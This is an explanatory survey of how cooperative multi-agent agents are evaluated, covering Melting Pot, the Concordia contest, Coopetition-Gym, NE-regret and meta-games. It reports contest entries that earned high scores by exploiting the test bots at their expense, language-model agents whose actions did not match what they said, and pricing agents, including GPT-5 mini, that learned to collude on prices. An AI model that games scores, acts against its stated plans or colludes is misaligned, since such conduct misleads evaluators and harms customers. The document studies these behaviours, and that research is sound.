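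A scenario is in resident mode when focal agents outnumber bots, and it usually tests whether the focal agents' way of cooperating still works when a few unfamiliar agents are present. In visitor mode, bots outnumber focal agents, and the scenario often tests whether the focal agents can adapt to conventions they did not help form. Leibo and colleagues liken these two cases to those facing a self-driving car company, which can't know whether its cars will be a small minority or most of the traffic. A third mode, universalisation, fills every place with copies of one agent.

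To make a bot, the designers decide how it should behave and reward that behaviour directly, using information about the game that the focal agents never get. For more complicated behaviour, they train several simple skills and write a short program that switches between them. They then watch each bot play 10 to 30 episodes and reject any that don't behave as intended.

The first version of Melting Pot had about 85 scenarios in 21 substrates, with 2 to 16 players. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 250 scenarios in over 50 substrates and added games in which players have different roles. Most of the scenarios have mixed incentives.

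### Good in training, poor in the scenarios

Leibo and colleagues tested three algorithms: A3C, a standard method; V-MPO, a newer one; and OPRE, designed for games with several agents. Except in zero-sum games, they also trained a "prosocial" version of each, in which every agent received the average reward of all players. Every agent trained for a billion steps.

In the stag hunt and in a version of the opera-and-football game, prosocial A3C and OPRE agents scored about as well in training as the selfish ones. In the test scenarios, the prosocial agents' scores were closer to those of random play. They had met only cooperators in training, so they learned only to cooperate, and bots that defected exploited them. An evaluator who looked only at training returns would have missed this. In Clean Up, however, only the prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random play.

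Universalisation tests an agent by making every player a copy of it. In a game where players have to keep two chemical cycles running, OPRE agents did badly on this test, although they did well in training and in the other scenarios. Some had learned specialised jobs that relied on other players doing the rest.

Agapiou and colleagues repeated the comparison with three training runs per algorithm instead of one. A3C, slightly modified and renamed ACB, moved from last place to first, followed by V-MPO and then OPRE. The researchers think the main reason was a module that rescales rewards during learning, which only V-MPO had used in 2021. But the scenarios and the computing set-up had also changed, so the comparison can't confirm this. In the stag hunt, prosocial agents were now among the best, although the earlier study had used this game as an example of their weakness.

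Melting Pot's score normalisation can also mislead. In each scenario, the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The designers expected the worst to be a random agent and the best to be an exploiter trained directly in that scenario. In the game Coins, random play earns a large negative return. If it earns −100, say, while the best agent earns 10 and mutual defection earns 0, defection gets a normalised score of 0.91. Every algorithm appeared to do well in Coins, but none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat all the trained agents because it stayed out of the way of competent bots.

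### The Melting Pot contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a 2023 public contest that used four of the substrates. Teams could practise on 22 public scenarios, and the final ranking used 51 others, with 80 episodes in each. Of the 23 teams in the final, 8 beat the best earlier baseline. Teams had spent ten days adjusting their agents to scores from 12 of the 51 scenarios, so the final was not a completely blind test. Each team could also enter up to three submissions and keep its best score.

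The winning entry used no learning, and its designers wrote separate rules for each substrate. In a game about claiming territory, its agents began with a fixed sequence of moves and treated any neighbour that didn't perform the same sequence as a background player. They then attacked background players that came within reach. Videos of submitted agents show two focal agents eliminating the only background player and dividing the territory between themselves.

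This is good play under the contest's scoring rule, which counts only focal returns. But the organisers had defined cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, which they measured by everyone's total reward. Teams with high focal returns often left the background players with low ones, and the problem was worst among hand-written policies. The top two teams also ranked high because of their results in a few substrates, and did very badly in others. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that they should have ranked teams on each substrate separately, designed more varied scenarios and used several measures of social welfare.

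The ranking stayed the same when the interquartile mean over episodes replaced the mean, although the scores were closer. This check only reduces the influence of unusual episodes, so it doesn't show whether the ranking would hold for a different set of scenarios.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, examined which kinds of scenario earned the leading entries their points. Each scenario was labelled with the social abilities it was supposed to require, such as reciprocity or following conventions. The researchers modelled an entry's expected score as a product of seven factors, one for each label they kept. If a label applies to the scenario, its factor is the entry's estimated level of that ability. Otherwise, the factor is the entry's "base chance", which is the same for all labels that don't apply. The higher-scoring entries had a higher base chance, so they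 did better in scenarios that required none of these abilities. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions.

Tešić and colleagues suggest that the leaders may have exploited gaps in the evaluation. They also mention that the leaders may simply have been more competent at the games, which fits the results too. The labels are too coarse to show which explanation is right. For example, "teaching" and "sanctioning" applied to exactly the same scenarios, so no analysis of these scores can separate them.

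### Equality, sustainability and the returns of others

Leibo and colleagues had proposed the background players' average return as a secondary measure from the start. In their experiments, it was higher on average when the focal agents were prosocial, except in the cooking and chemistry games, where prosocial agents had learned too little to be useful partners. This measure could have revealed which contest entries did well at the bots' expense. It can't replace the focal return, though, because an agent could raise the background players' return by letting them exploit it.

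They also measured how equally the background players' returns were distributed. For $k$ players with returns $r_1, \dots, r_k$, and with $r_i^+ = \max(0, r_i)$, equality is

$$Q = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |r_i^+ - r_j^+|}{2k \sum_i r_i^+}.$$

$Q$ is one minus the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. In the demand game, $Q$ is 1 if the players get 5 each and 0.8 if one gets 7 and the other 3, so it distinguishes the two splits, unlike distance to equilibrium and total reward. But $Q$ is also 1 if both players demand 3 and waste the other 4 units, so it is useful only alongside a measure of how much the players earned.

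Like total reward, equality depends on the units. Tripling player 1's payoffs turns the even split into 15 and 5, and $Q$ falls to 0.75. Replacing negative returns with zero makes a player who loses 100 count the same as one who breaks even. Leibo and colleagues describe $Q$ as 0 when one player gets everything, but the formula gives $1/k$, which is 0.5 with two players and 0.125 with eight. Comparing scenarios with different numbers of players could therefore be misleading.

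On the two secondary measures in the game of chicken, prosocial agents greatly raised the bots' average return but made the bots' individual returns slightly less equal, probably because only some of the bots found a prosocial agent to exploit.

Games with a shared resource also need a measure of sustainability, and a common one is the average time at which players collect their rewards. In Commons Harvest, apples stop growing back in any patch that the players have picked bare. In a 1,000-step episode, a steady harvest gives a value of about 500, while stripping the orchard evenly over the first 100 steps gives about 50. The timing helps show whether a low return came from players destroying the orchard or being slow to find the apples.

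### Language-model agents in the Concordia contest

The successor to the Melting Pot contest tested agents built on language models. It used Concordia, a text-based simulator in which players describe what they want to do and a game master, also a language model, decides what happens. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. The five substrates involved haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends, deciding whether to join a strike, negotiating an alliance between two villages, and playing small social dilemmas on a reality show.

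The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Every agent ran on the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that nobody could win by paying for a stronger one. Teams wrote only the code around the model, such as its memory and prompts. Using one model made the contest fairer, but the scores come from a small model released in 2024 and are weak evidence of what current models can do.

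The final evaluation used 14 new scenarios, again with the tested agents in the majority or the minority. Raw scores were not comparable across scenarios, so Smith and colleagues ranked the agents mainly by Elo, the chess rating system, which predicts future results from past wins and losses. They also rescaled each scenario's scores so that the lowest possible score was 0 and the highest was 1. The average rescaled score was 0.426, and only five agents did clearly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent.

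Smith and colleagues had labelled the abilities each scenario required before the contest began. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. These estimates are hard to interpret because there were so few games. The contest's description of the games lists "coordination" only for the pub game and "convention following" only for the reality show, so either effect could be due to something else about that game.

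The agents often got distracted from their task, made selfish choices or lost track of their goals, and participants reported that an agent's actions frequently didn't match what it had said. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher during development than in the final evaluation, which suggests that these participants had tuned their agents too closely to the public scenarios.

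The five best agents and the baseline then played each other. The leader of the previous round, with an Elo rating of 1588, came last with 1433, below the baseline. The winner had been fourth, with 1564. Rankings based on voting rules also put the new winner first, but placed the former leader fourth. Some of the change may be noise, because the former leader's original 24-point lead over the winner predicts winning only about 53 percent of the time under the usual Elo formula. Still, the former leader's success among the organisers' bots did not carry over to games with the other finalists.

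### Who chooses the population?

The demand game shows how easily the choice of opponents can determine how agents rank. Suppose one agent always demands 3, another always demands 5 and a third always demands 7, and each plays against three kinds of bot.

| Agent under test | Bot demands 3 | Bot demands 5 | Bot demands 7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always demands 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 |
| Always demands 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.33 |
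| Always demands 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2.33 |

With one scenario for each bot, the agent that demands 5 has the highest average score. If the designer adds two more scenarios with the bot that demands 3, the agents that demand 3, 5 and 7 average 3, 4 and 4.2, so the agent that demands 7 wins. If the two extra scenarios use the bot that demands 7 instead, the averages are 3, 2 and 1.4, and the agent that demands 3 wins. A scenario in which each agent meets a copy of itself would add scores of 3, 5 and 0, which is one reason to test agents in the majority as well as the minority.

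Something similar happened in the first Melting Pot study, where V-MPO came first because it did better in competitive games such as King of the Hill. All three algorithms performed about equally in games with mixed motives, so V-MPO's lead depended on how many competitive games the suite contained. Leibo and colleagues acknowledged that the ranking depended on how much each scenario counted toward the overall score, and called their own averaging simple.

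Running more episodes doesn't help with this. In the Melting Pot contest, 80 episodes per scenario gave narrow confidence intervals with little overlap between teams, but those intervals apply only to the 51 scenarios tested. A more relevant check is to leave out one scenario or one substrate at a time and see whether the teams' ranking changes. Some rating methods also correct for opponents that are over-represented in the pool.

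A fixed population makes results repeatable. A researcher can test a new algorithm against the same bots years later, and adding it doesn't change the older agents' scores. If the tested agents only played each other, every new entrant would change the test for the rest. The scoring scale must also be fixed, like the one the contest took from the earlier baselines.

A fixed population also tests generalisation directly, as held-out images do for an image classifier. If prosocial agents perform very badly when they meet defectors, that is a real weakness regardless of the scenario's weight in the average. Failures in individual scenarios are therefore stronger evidence than the overall ranking. A high average shows only that an agent copes with the kinds of player the designers thought of.

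The test also becomes less useful once designers know the bots. Melting Pot forbids training on the test scenarios, but the organisers of its contest planned to publish all 51 of their test scenarios. Teams that study these could write rules for those bots, much as the winner wrote rules for each substrate.

### Changing the rewards

The designer of a test also chooses how far the agents' interests overlap. In *Coopetition-Gym v1*, Pant and Yu (2026) vary this overlap while leaving the rest of the game unchanged. Their platform has 20 environments, each with two to six agents and 40 to 200 steps. At each step, an agent decides how much of a fixed budget to put into cooperation. The environments fall into four groups, focused on interdependence, trust, collective action and reciprocity.

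If $p_i$ is agent $i$'s payoff from the game and $n$ is the number of agents, the reward it learns from takes one of three forms:

$$r_i^{\text{private}} = p_i, \qquad r_i^{\text{integrated}} = p_i + \sum_{j \ne i} D_{ij}\, p_j, \qquad r_i^{\text{cooperative}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j p_j.$$

The weight $D_{ij}$, between 0 and 1, sets how much agent $i$ values agent $j$'s payoff. In an environment based on a joint venture between Samsung and Sony, Sony's weight on Samsung's payoff is 0.86 and Samsung's weight on Sony's is 0.64, because Sony depended more on its partner. Pant and Yu trained 16 algorithms in these environments under all three rewards, with seven seeds, so each environment has three rankings of the algorithms, one for each reward.

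The main reported reversals in ranking are between algorithms in which each agent learns only from its own observations and rewards, and algorithms in which agents share information during training but act separately afterwards. Sharing information helped in the games about interdependence and collective action, but independent learners did as well or better in those about trust and reciprocity. A benchmark with only one of these kinds of game could therefore favour one family of algorithms over the other. Varying the reward also showed that one algorithm, MASAC, became unstable late in training in some of the collective-action games, affecting 14 of 140 result files. A single reward setting would have hidden this failure.

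Changing the reward can create a different game, so the ranking of algorithms may change even if none of them is fragile. For example, both players in the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as before, might use the integrated reward with the same weight $D$. Against a cooperator, cooperating then earns $3 + 3D$ and defecting earns 5. Against a defector, cooperating earns $5D$ and defecting earns $1 + D$. Defecting is therefore always better when $D$ is below 1/4, and cooperating is always better when $D$ is above 2/3. Between those values, each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, as in chicken.

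The rewards are also on different scales. With $D = 0.5$, mutual cooperation earns each player 4.5 under the integrated reward but 3 under the other two. To find out which training reward leads to better outcomes, an evaluator should compare the agents' underlying payoffs $p_i$.

The standard evaluation scores agents on their returns after training together, so it doesn't test them with unfamiliar partners. Coopetition-Gym includes an audit that sets every agent's cooperation to a series of fixed levels and checks whether one agent could gain at the others' expense by contributing less. But the fixed actions replace the trained policies, so the audit gives the same result for every algorithm and can't show whether a trained agent would exploit the others. As Pant and Yu point out, it measures the opportunities for exploitation in the environment.

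## Treating the choice of algorithm as a game

When an evaluator tests agents against a fixed set of bots, the ranking depends on how often each bot appears. The evaluator can weight opponents less arbitrarily by asking which ones an agent would meet if everybody chose sensibly. Suppose two companies each train a program to negotiate for them, and each can choose from several algorithms. How well one company's algorithm works depends on which algorithm the other uses. The choice of algorithm is therefore also a game, with its own best responses and equilibria.

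### From matches to a payoff table

The method for studying such a game is called empirical game-theoretic analysis. The analyst picks a limited set of strategies, simulates every combination of them many times, and enters the average payoffs in a table. The analyst then treats each strategy as a single move and looks for best responses and equilibria. The table is called an empirical game, and also a meta-game if its strategies are whole training algorithms or the agents they produce. According to *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024), researchers have used the method for over twenty years on games too complex to solve on paper, including auctions, financial markets and cyber-security.

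A negotiation may have billions of situations in which a player has to make a decision, but the table for a meta-game of ten algorithms has only ten rows and ten columns. However, an equilibrium of the table is stable only against the strategies in it, so a player might still gain by switching to one the analyst never simulated.

A meta-game looks much like a cross-play matrix and requires the same kind of simulation. A cross-play score averages the entries, which treats every pairing as equally likely, whereas the players in a meta-game choose among the algorithms, so some pairings matter more than others.

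### Uniform score and NE-regret

Two statistics summarise how well a strategy does in a meta-game. Write $u(m, m')$ for the average payoff of strategy $m$ against strategy $m'$. The uniform score is the average payoff against all $M$ strategies in the pool, each counted equally:

$$\mathrm{Uniform}(m) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m'} u(m, m').$$

NE-regret instead uses opponents who play an equilibrium of the meta-game. Let $\sigma^*$ be a symmetric equilibrium, in which all players randomise over the strategies in the same way. Then

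$$\mathrm{NE\text{-}regret}(m) = u(\sigma^*, \sigma^*) - u(m, \sigma^*),$$

which is how much a player loses by using $m$ while everybody else follows $\sigma^*$. It can't be negative, because nobody gains by leaving an equilibrium, and it is zero for every strategy that the equilibrium uses. The idea is that sensible opponents should count for more than obviously bad ones, since a player is less likely to meet the bad ones.

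For example, in the demand game, two players get what they ask for only if their demands total 10 or less. A pool might contain three agents that always demand 3, 5 and 7 respectively. Their uniform scores are the averages they earned earlier against one bot of each kind, so the agent that demands 5 ranks first. The meta-game has three symmetric equilibria, and each gives different regrets.

| What the opponents do | Equilibrium payoff | NE-regret of demanding 3 | NE-regret of demanding 5 | NE-regret of demanding 7 |
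|---|---|---|---|---|
| All demand 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Demand 3 with probability 3/7 and 7 with probability 4/7 | 3 | 0 | 6/7 | 0 |
| Demand 3, 5 and 7 with probabilities 3/7, 6/35 and 2/5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For example, if the opponents demand 3 with probability 3/7 and 7 otherwise, an agent that demands 5 gets a deal 3/7 of the time. It earns 15/7 on average, which is 6/7 less than the equilibrium payoff of 3. The agent that demands 7 is the worst of the three if everyone else demands 5, but ties for best against this mixture. The payoffs are exact and no training is involved, so the ranking changes because of which equilibrium the evaluator chooses, not because of noise.

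A common rule is to choose the equilibrium with the highest entropy,

$$H(\sigma) = -\sum_m \sigma(m)\log \sigma(m),$$

which is larger when the probabilities are spread more evenly over more strategies. With natural logarithms, the three equilibria have entropies of 0, 0.68 and 1.03, so the rule selects the one that uses all three demands. This gives every agent a regret of zero, and the evaluator learns nothing about which is better. It also selects an equilibrium in which both players earn 3, although they could earn 5 each in another. Entropy measures how varied the opponents are, which is useful for testing robustness, but it has no connection with how well the players do.

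### Computer makers and hidden spies

NE-regret comes from *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game* (Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman, 2007), a study of a trading tournament. In the supply-chain game of the annual Trading Agent Competition, six programs run rival computer manufacturers for 220 simulated days, buying components and selling finished machines, and the program with the highest profit wins. Tournament results cover only the groups of programs that met, so Jordan and colleagues ran more than 12,000 games among programs that the teams had released after the 2005 and 2006 tournaments. They also adjusted each profit for customer demand, since high demand raises every program's profit.

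They then found an equilibrium among the 2006 programs and ranked eleven programs by how much a player would lose by switching from the equilibrium to each one. Three programs from 2006 had a loss of zero. TacTex-05, which had won the 2005 tournament with an average profit of 4.74 million dollars in the final, came last, with a loss of 5.96 million. The analysis could have prevented a mistake by the researchers' own team. The team played the 2006 semi-finals with a version of its program that had a loss of zero, but replaced it for the final with a version that had a loss of 0.95 million.

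The result for TacTex-05 needs some caution because the released version could not learn from one game to the next, as the tournament version could, and had to play under the slightly different rules of 2006. The programs also generally did badly in games with copies of themselves, which were common in these simulations but never occurred in the tournament. Jordan and colleagues acknowledged that designers may not care about this weakness.

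They found only one symmetric equilibrium for 2006, but proposed averaging the losses over several equilibria in games that have more. In the demand game, an equal-weighted average gives regrets of 2/3, 2/7 and 5/3 for demanding 3, 5 and 7, so demanding 5 ranks first. Demanding 3 ranks first instead whenever the equilibrium in which all demand 5 gets less than 3/7 of the weight of the one that mixes 3 and 7. Averaging therefore requires the evaluator to find the equilibria and choose their weights.

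In *Selecting Strategies Using Empirical Game Models*, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2008) compared methods for choosing strategies instead of the strategies themselves. An empirical game is a noisy estimate, so a player who trusts it too much may pick a strategy that only looked good by chance. They treated each general method for picking a strategy from such an estimate as a move in a meta-game. A training algorithm is similar to these methods because it also takes in a game and produces a strategy.

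Meta-games have also helped evaluate agents in games with more than two players. In *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019) built DeepRole, an agent for the five-player game Avalon, in which two of the players are secretly spies. In their meta-game, each player chooses between DeepRole and two simpler agents. They modelled a large population in which more successful agents gradually become more common. The population can settle at more than one equilibrium, but it reaches the one where everyone uses DeepRole from the largest range of starting points. They also compared versions of DeepRole that planned for 10, 30 or 100 rounds before each move. Each version was stable once everyone used it, but the population settled on versions that planned more from a larger range of starting points. The size of this range can therefore be used to compare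 equilibria that are all stable, though it depends on how the population is assumed to change.

### Resampling whole training runs

In these earlier studies, the strategies were mostly finished programs. Li and Wellman adapted the method to deep reinforcement learning, where one algorithm produces a different agent with each seed. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train each algorithm several times with different seeds.
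2. For each algorithm, draw the same number of runs from its own runs, with replacement. Treat the algorithm as a player who picks one of the drawn runs at random.
3. Fill in the payoff table between the algorithms.
4. Find an equilibrium and compute the statistics of interest, such as NE-regret.
5. Return to the second step, and repeat until the spread of each statistic is clear.

This is the bootstrap that single-agent researchers use, applied to combinations of seeds. The repetition needs no new matches. The researchers first simulate every pair of trained agents and store the results, and each resample then only changes how much each stored result counts. If $w^m_k$ is the share of draws in which run $k$ of algorithm $m$ was picked, the entry for algorithm $m$ against $m'$ in a two-player game is

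$$u(m, m') = \sum_{k,l} w^m_k\, w^{m'}_l \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[u_1\big(\pi_1^{m,k}, \pi_2^{m',l}\big) + u_2\big(\pi_1^{m',l}, \pi_2^{m,k}\big)\Big].$$

The two terms in brackets correspond to algorithm $m$ playing as player 1 and as player 2. In a negotiation, the player who makes the first offer may have an advantage, so each algorithm has to play both roles equally often. This makes the meta-game symmetric even when the underlying game isn't. An evaluator who cares more about one role would keep the two terms separate.

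For the fourth step, Li and Wellman use the equilibrium with the highest entropy, a choice known as Nash averaging. Finding it is hard in general but feasible for a two-player table of modest size. Their optimisation program has a yes-or-no variable for each algorithm. An algorithm marked yes may be part of the mixture and must earn exactly the equilibrium payoff, while one marked no has zero probability and may earn less. They solve the program to find a mixture that meets these conditions and has entropy within 0.05 of the maximum.

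The resampling can favour algorithms whose agents do well only with their training partners. The meta-game includes matches between an algorithm and itself. Two companies that use the same algorithm would train separately, so their agents would come from different runs. But with ten runs, a tenth of an algorithm's pairings with itself put an agent with its own training partner. Resampling can draw the same run twice, which raises the average share to 19 percent. If an algorithm's agents earn 3 with their training partner and 1 with anyone else, two separately trained agents would earn 1 each, but the resampled tables would give 1.38 on average. Leaving out pairings from the same run would remove this bias.

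### Seventeen negotiators

Li and Wellman tried the framework on a negotiation game called Deal or No Deal. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a pool of three kinds of goods. Each has private values for the goods, scaled so that the whole pool is worth 10 to each player. For example, the pool might have one book, two hats and three balls, with player 1 valuing the book at 4 and each hat at 3, and player 2 valuing the book at 1 and each ball at 3. If player 1 gets the book and hats and player 2 gets the balls, player 1's share is worth 10 to them and player 2's is worth 9. Other divisions can waste much of this value. Both players want a good deal, and they get nothing without one, but each wants the larger share.

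The researchers used two versions of the game. In the first, the players have up to ten rounds and there is no penalty for delay, so whoever makes the last offer can make it a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The second version penalizes delay. It has up to thirty rounds, but each round has a 1/8 chance of ending the game without a deal, and the value of a deal shrinks by 6.5 percent per round. A deal otherwise worth 7 points is worth only about 5 if the players reach it in the fifth round.

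The pool had 17 entries, of which 14 were learning algorithms and three were simple scripts. The learning algorithms included independent PPO (IDPPO) and R-NaD, which DeepMind had used for the board game Stratego. Another, FCP, trains an agent to play well with partners of different skill levels. Several used G-Search, Li and Wellman's own method, which simulates 200 possible continuations before each move. G-Search can use networks from its own training or from another algorithm, so G-Search-IDPPO adds search to IDPPO's networks. VA-Search is a similar method based on AlphaZero. Among the scripts, Tough never accepts an offer and always demands as much as it can, Soft accepts everything, and the third chooses at random.

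Training each of the 17 entries with ten seeds produced 170 agents and 28,900 ways to pair them. Li and Wellman simulated each pairing 20,000 times, for a total of about 578 million negotiations, and then analysed a million resampled meta-games. The table shows the mean results for ten of the entries. A lower NE-regret and a higher uniform score are better.

| Algorithm | NE-regret, free delay | Uniform score, free delay | NE-regret, costly delay | Uniform score, costly delay |
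|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Search-R-NaD | 0.002 | 6.158 | 0.000 | 6.147 |
| G-Search | 0.010 | 6.215 | 0.005 | 6.078 |
| R-NaD | 0.045 | 5.977 | 0.045 | 6.121 |
| VA-Search | 0.092 | 6.074 | 0.075 | 6.058 |
| G-Search-IDPPO | 0.480 | 6.088 | 0.450 | 5.820 |
| IDPPO | 0.766 | 5.645 | 0.749 | 5.504 |
| FCP | 1.116 | 5.804 | 0.360 | 5.864 |
| Tough | 1.801 | 4.017 | 4.542 | 2.685 |
| Soft | 3.189 | 3.773 | 1.918 | 4.352 |
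| Random | 4.274 | 2.391 | 4.161 | 2.370 |

The same four algorithms have the lowest NE-regret in both versions, in the same order, but the differences among the leaders are small compared with the uncertainty. With free delay, the 95 percent margin for G-Search is 0.046, so these results don't show that G-Search-R-NaD is better.

The two metrics rank G-Search-IDPPO and R-NaD in opposite order. With free delay, G-Search-IDPPO has the higher uniform score, 6.088 against 5.977, and the 95 percent intervals don't overlap. But its NE-regret is more than ten times R-NaD's. The uniform score counts the three scripts as much as the strongest algorithms, and earning about 0.6 points more against each script would account for the whole difference. Li and Wellman conclude that success against weak opponents can distort the uniform score. They add that an evaluator who has reason to expect opponents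 with particular flaws should measure regret against those opponents instead.

Tough ranks above Soft when delay is free and below it when delay is costly, whichever metric is used. Free delay helps Tough because an opponent can hold out for better terms and still accept Tough's offer at the end. When delay is costly, the game may end before the opponent gives in, which probably explains why Tough does so badly. By NE-regret, it is then even worse than choosing at random. Both versions of the game have the same goods and the same pool of algorithms, so a ranking from one negotiation game may not apply to another with different rules about time.

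Distance to equilibrium would not have separated the learning algorithms in this way. Li and Wellman estimated it by training PPO exploiters and found that most of the algorithms reliably produced approximate equilibria. Even an exact distance of zero would only describe how an agent plays with the partners it trained with.

In both versions, the method with search had lower NE-regret than its counterpart without search in all five pairs. But search takes extra computation at every move, so the methods were not compared at equal computation. The PPO agents may also be weaker than they could have been, because Li and Wellman tuned the learning rates but set PPO's entropy coefficient to 0.01, well below the values that worked best for Rudolph and colleagues in zero-sum games. It is unclear whether higher values would also work better in a negotiation.

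### Bargaining scores and best-response graphs

NE-regret considers only what an agent earns for itself. To measure whether it also leaves its opponent with a good deal, Li and Wellman multiply the two payoffs:

$$\mathrm{Bargaining}(m) = u(m, \sigma^*) \cdot u(\sigma^*, m).$$

When the score is the product of the two payoffs, an agent that earns 8 and leaves its opponent with 1 scores 8, while one that earns 4 and leaves its opponent with 4 scores 16. No deal is a natural zero point for the product, as it is in the demand game.

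With free delay, Tough earns more for itself than Soft does, but its bargaining score is only 6.6, compared with 27.0 for Soft. With costly delay, FCP's bargaining score of 43.3 is about the same as that of the three algorithms with the lowest NE-regret, but its NE-regret is 0.360. FCP therefore reaches deals that are good overall but gives more of the value to its opponents. Whether this is a weakness depends on whether the evaluator represents one of the negotiators or cares about both.

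A best-response graph has a point for each algorithm and an arrow from each algorithm to the one that earns the most against it. If an algorithm's arrow returns to itself, it is an equilibrium for everyone to use it. If two algorithms point to each other, there is an equilibrium in which one player uses each. In the demand game, 5 points to itself, and 3 and 7 point to each other.

Li and Wellman drew such a graph for every resampled meta-game and counted how often each arrow appeared. Many arrows led to G-Search-R-NaD, and the arrow from Soft led to Tough. Some algorithms lost most heavily to their own versions with search. IDPPO's arrow led back to itself in a noticeable share of the resamples, which fits earlier evidence that agents trained by self-play adapt too closely to agents trained the same way. The same-run pairings may explain some of these self-arrows. But a self-arrow doesn't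 prove that an algorithm generalises badly, because G-Search-R-NaD often had one too.

These arrows also show that the choice of equilibrium matters in this experiment, as it does in the demand game. Whenever IDPPO is the best response to itself, everyone using IDPPO is an equilibrium. An evaluator who chose that equilibrium would give IDPPO an NE-regret of zero and G-Search-R-NaD a positive one, reversing their order in the table. The maximum-entropy rule avoids this as long as a more varied equilibrium exists. The rule is a reasonable convention, but the reversed ranking would be more useful to someone entering a market where every other company already used IDPPO.

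### Pricing algorithms that learn to collude

A meta-game can also help predict whether a harmful outcome would persist if people were free to choose their algorithms. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) uses one to study programs that set prices for competing firms. Earlier experiments had shown that two such programs can learn to keep prices high without any agreement between the firms. But those experiments usually trained two identically configured learners together for a long time, sometimes more than a million rounds. Real firms choose their own software, and it has to deal with a competitor's software from the first day.

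Luo and colleagues trained 500 pairs of agents with Q-learning, a simple method that estimates how much each action is worth in each situation. This gave them 1,000 pricing policies, which they grouped by how much the policies had colluded with their training partners and how well they did against a best response. They then combined each group, plus a group of untrained random policies, with different speeds of learning during the test. After a preliminary round removed combinations that always did worse than others, the remaining ten became the strategies of the meta-game. To keep prior coordination out of the results, they never matched two policies that had trained together.

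In each match, two firms chose among 15 prices for 10,000 rounds, which is about three months if prices change every 15 minutes. The study measures collusion as

$$\text{collusion} = \frac{\bar r - \bar r^N}{\bar r^M - \bar r^N},$$

where $\bar r$ is the firms' average profit, $\bar r^N$ is their profit under normal competition, and $\bar r^M$ is what they would earn by acting as a single monopoly. Competition therefore gives 0 percent and full collusion gives 100 percent.

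When both firms had costs of 1, they still colluded. In one pure equilibrium, both firms start with a policy that colluded with its training partner and let it keep learning quickly, which leads to about 70 percent collusion. In the maximum-entropy equilibrium, firms do this about half the time and otherwise start with policies that collude but are harder to exploit. Collusion is then about 50 percent. The choice of equilibrium therefore affects both how serious the problem appears and how the algorithms rank.

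Collusion did not persist when one firm's costs were 20 percent lower. The lower-cost firm did best by starting with a policy that had learned to compete, since it could gain more by undercutting its rival. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues reported 75.9 percent collusion with an even larger cost difference, but both firms in that study used the same algorithm with the same settings. Letting each firm choose what was best for itself removed much of the collusion. However, the meta-game assumes that each firm knows the other's costs, which real firms often don't.

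Luo and colleagues also ran a much smaller test with language models, in which GPT-5 mini chose among four prices over 50 rounds. The six strategies differed in the instructions and the record of past games that the model received. Two strategies formed pure equilibria, and their profits against themselves and each other were close to those under full collusion. When the model received neither instructions on strategy nor a record of past games, it mostly charged competitive prices.

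Collusion is a success for the firms. The strategies in the collusive equilibrium have an NE-regret of zero, and total reward and the product of the two profits would both be higher than under competitive pricing. But collusion harms customers by raising prices, and because customers aren't players in the meta-game, no statistic based only on the players' payoffs can measure this harm. An evaluator who cares about people outside the game has to record the effects on them separately, for instance by measuring the prices they pay.

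### Adding and removing strategies

The equilibrium of a meta-game depends on which strategies are in it, so adding one can change the NE-regret of all the others. Suppose the pool for a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used earlier, contains an agent that always cooperates and one that always defects. The only equilibrium is for everyone to defect, so the defector's NE-regret is 0 and the cooperator's is 10. Adding a grim-trigger agent, which punishes any defection for the rest of the game, creates a new equilibrium in which everyone uses grim trigger and each player earns 30. A defector playing against grim trigger earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Measured against this new equilibrium, the defector's NE-regret is 16 and the cooperator's is 0.

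The maximum-entropy rule gives another answer. Grim trigger and unconditional cooperation earn the same when nobody defects, so a mixture of the two is an equilibrium as long as enough players use grim trigger to make defection unprofitable. The rule selects the most even of these mixtures, in which 5/9 of the players use grim trigger and 4/9 always cooperate. Against this mixture, a defector averages 30, the same as the other two agents. All three therefore have an NE-regret of zero, even though the defector exploits every unconditional cooperator it meets.

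In the collusion study, which used trained agents, Luo and colleagues added policies that started with lower estimates of how much they could earn and were therefore quicker to expect competition. The equilibrium moved entirely to these new policies. The strategy from the 70 percent equilibrium, which previously had no regret, now had a regret of roughly 8 percent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, although it still had one of the highest uniform scores. In another test, they added a Q-learning agent with a random starting policy to a pool of agents trained with a different algorithm. The agent had done poorly among other Q-learning agents, but it became part of the equilibrium in this pool.

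Uniform scores also depend on the pool, but a new strategy adds only one number to each average, so with 17 strategies in the pool, it can't change a score by much. The same strategy can change NE-regret greatly if it changes the equilibrium, or have no effect if it is so weak that no equilibrium uses it. An evaluator can test for this sensitivity by removing one algorithm at a time and recalculating the statistics, which requires no new matches.

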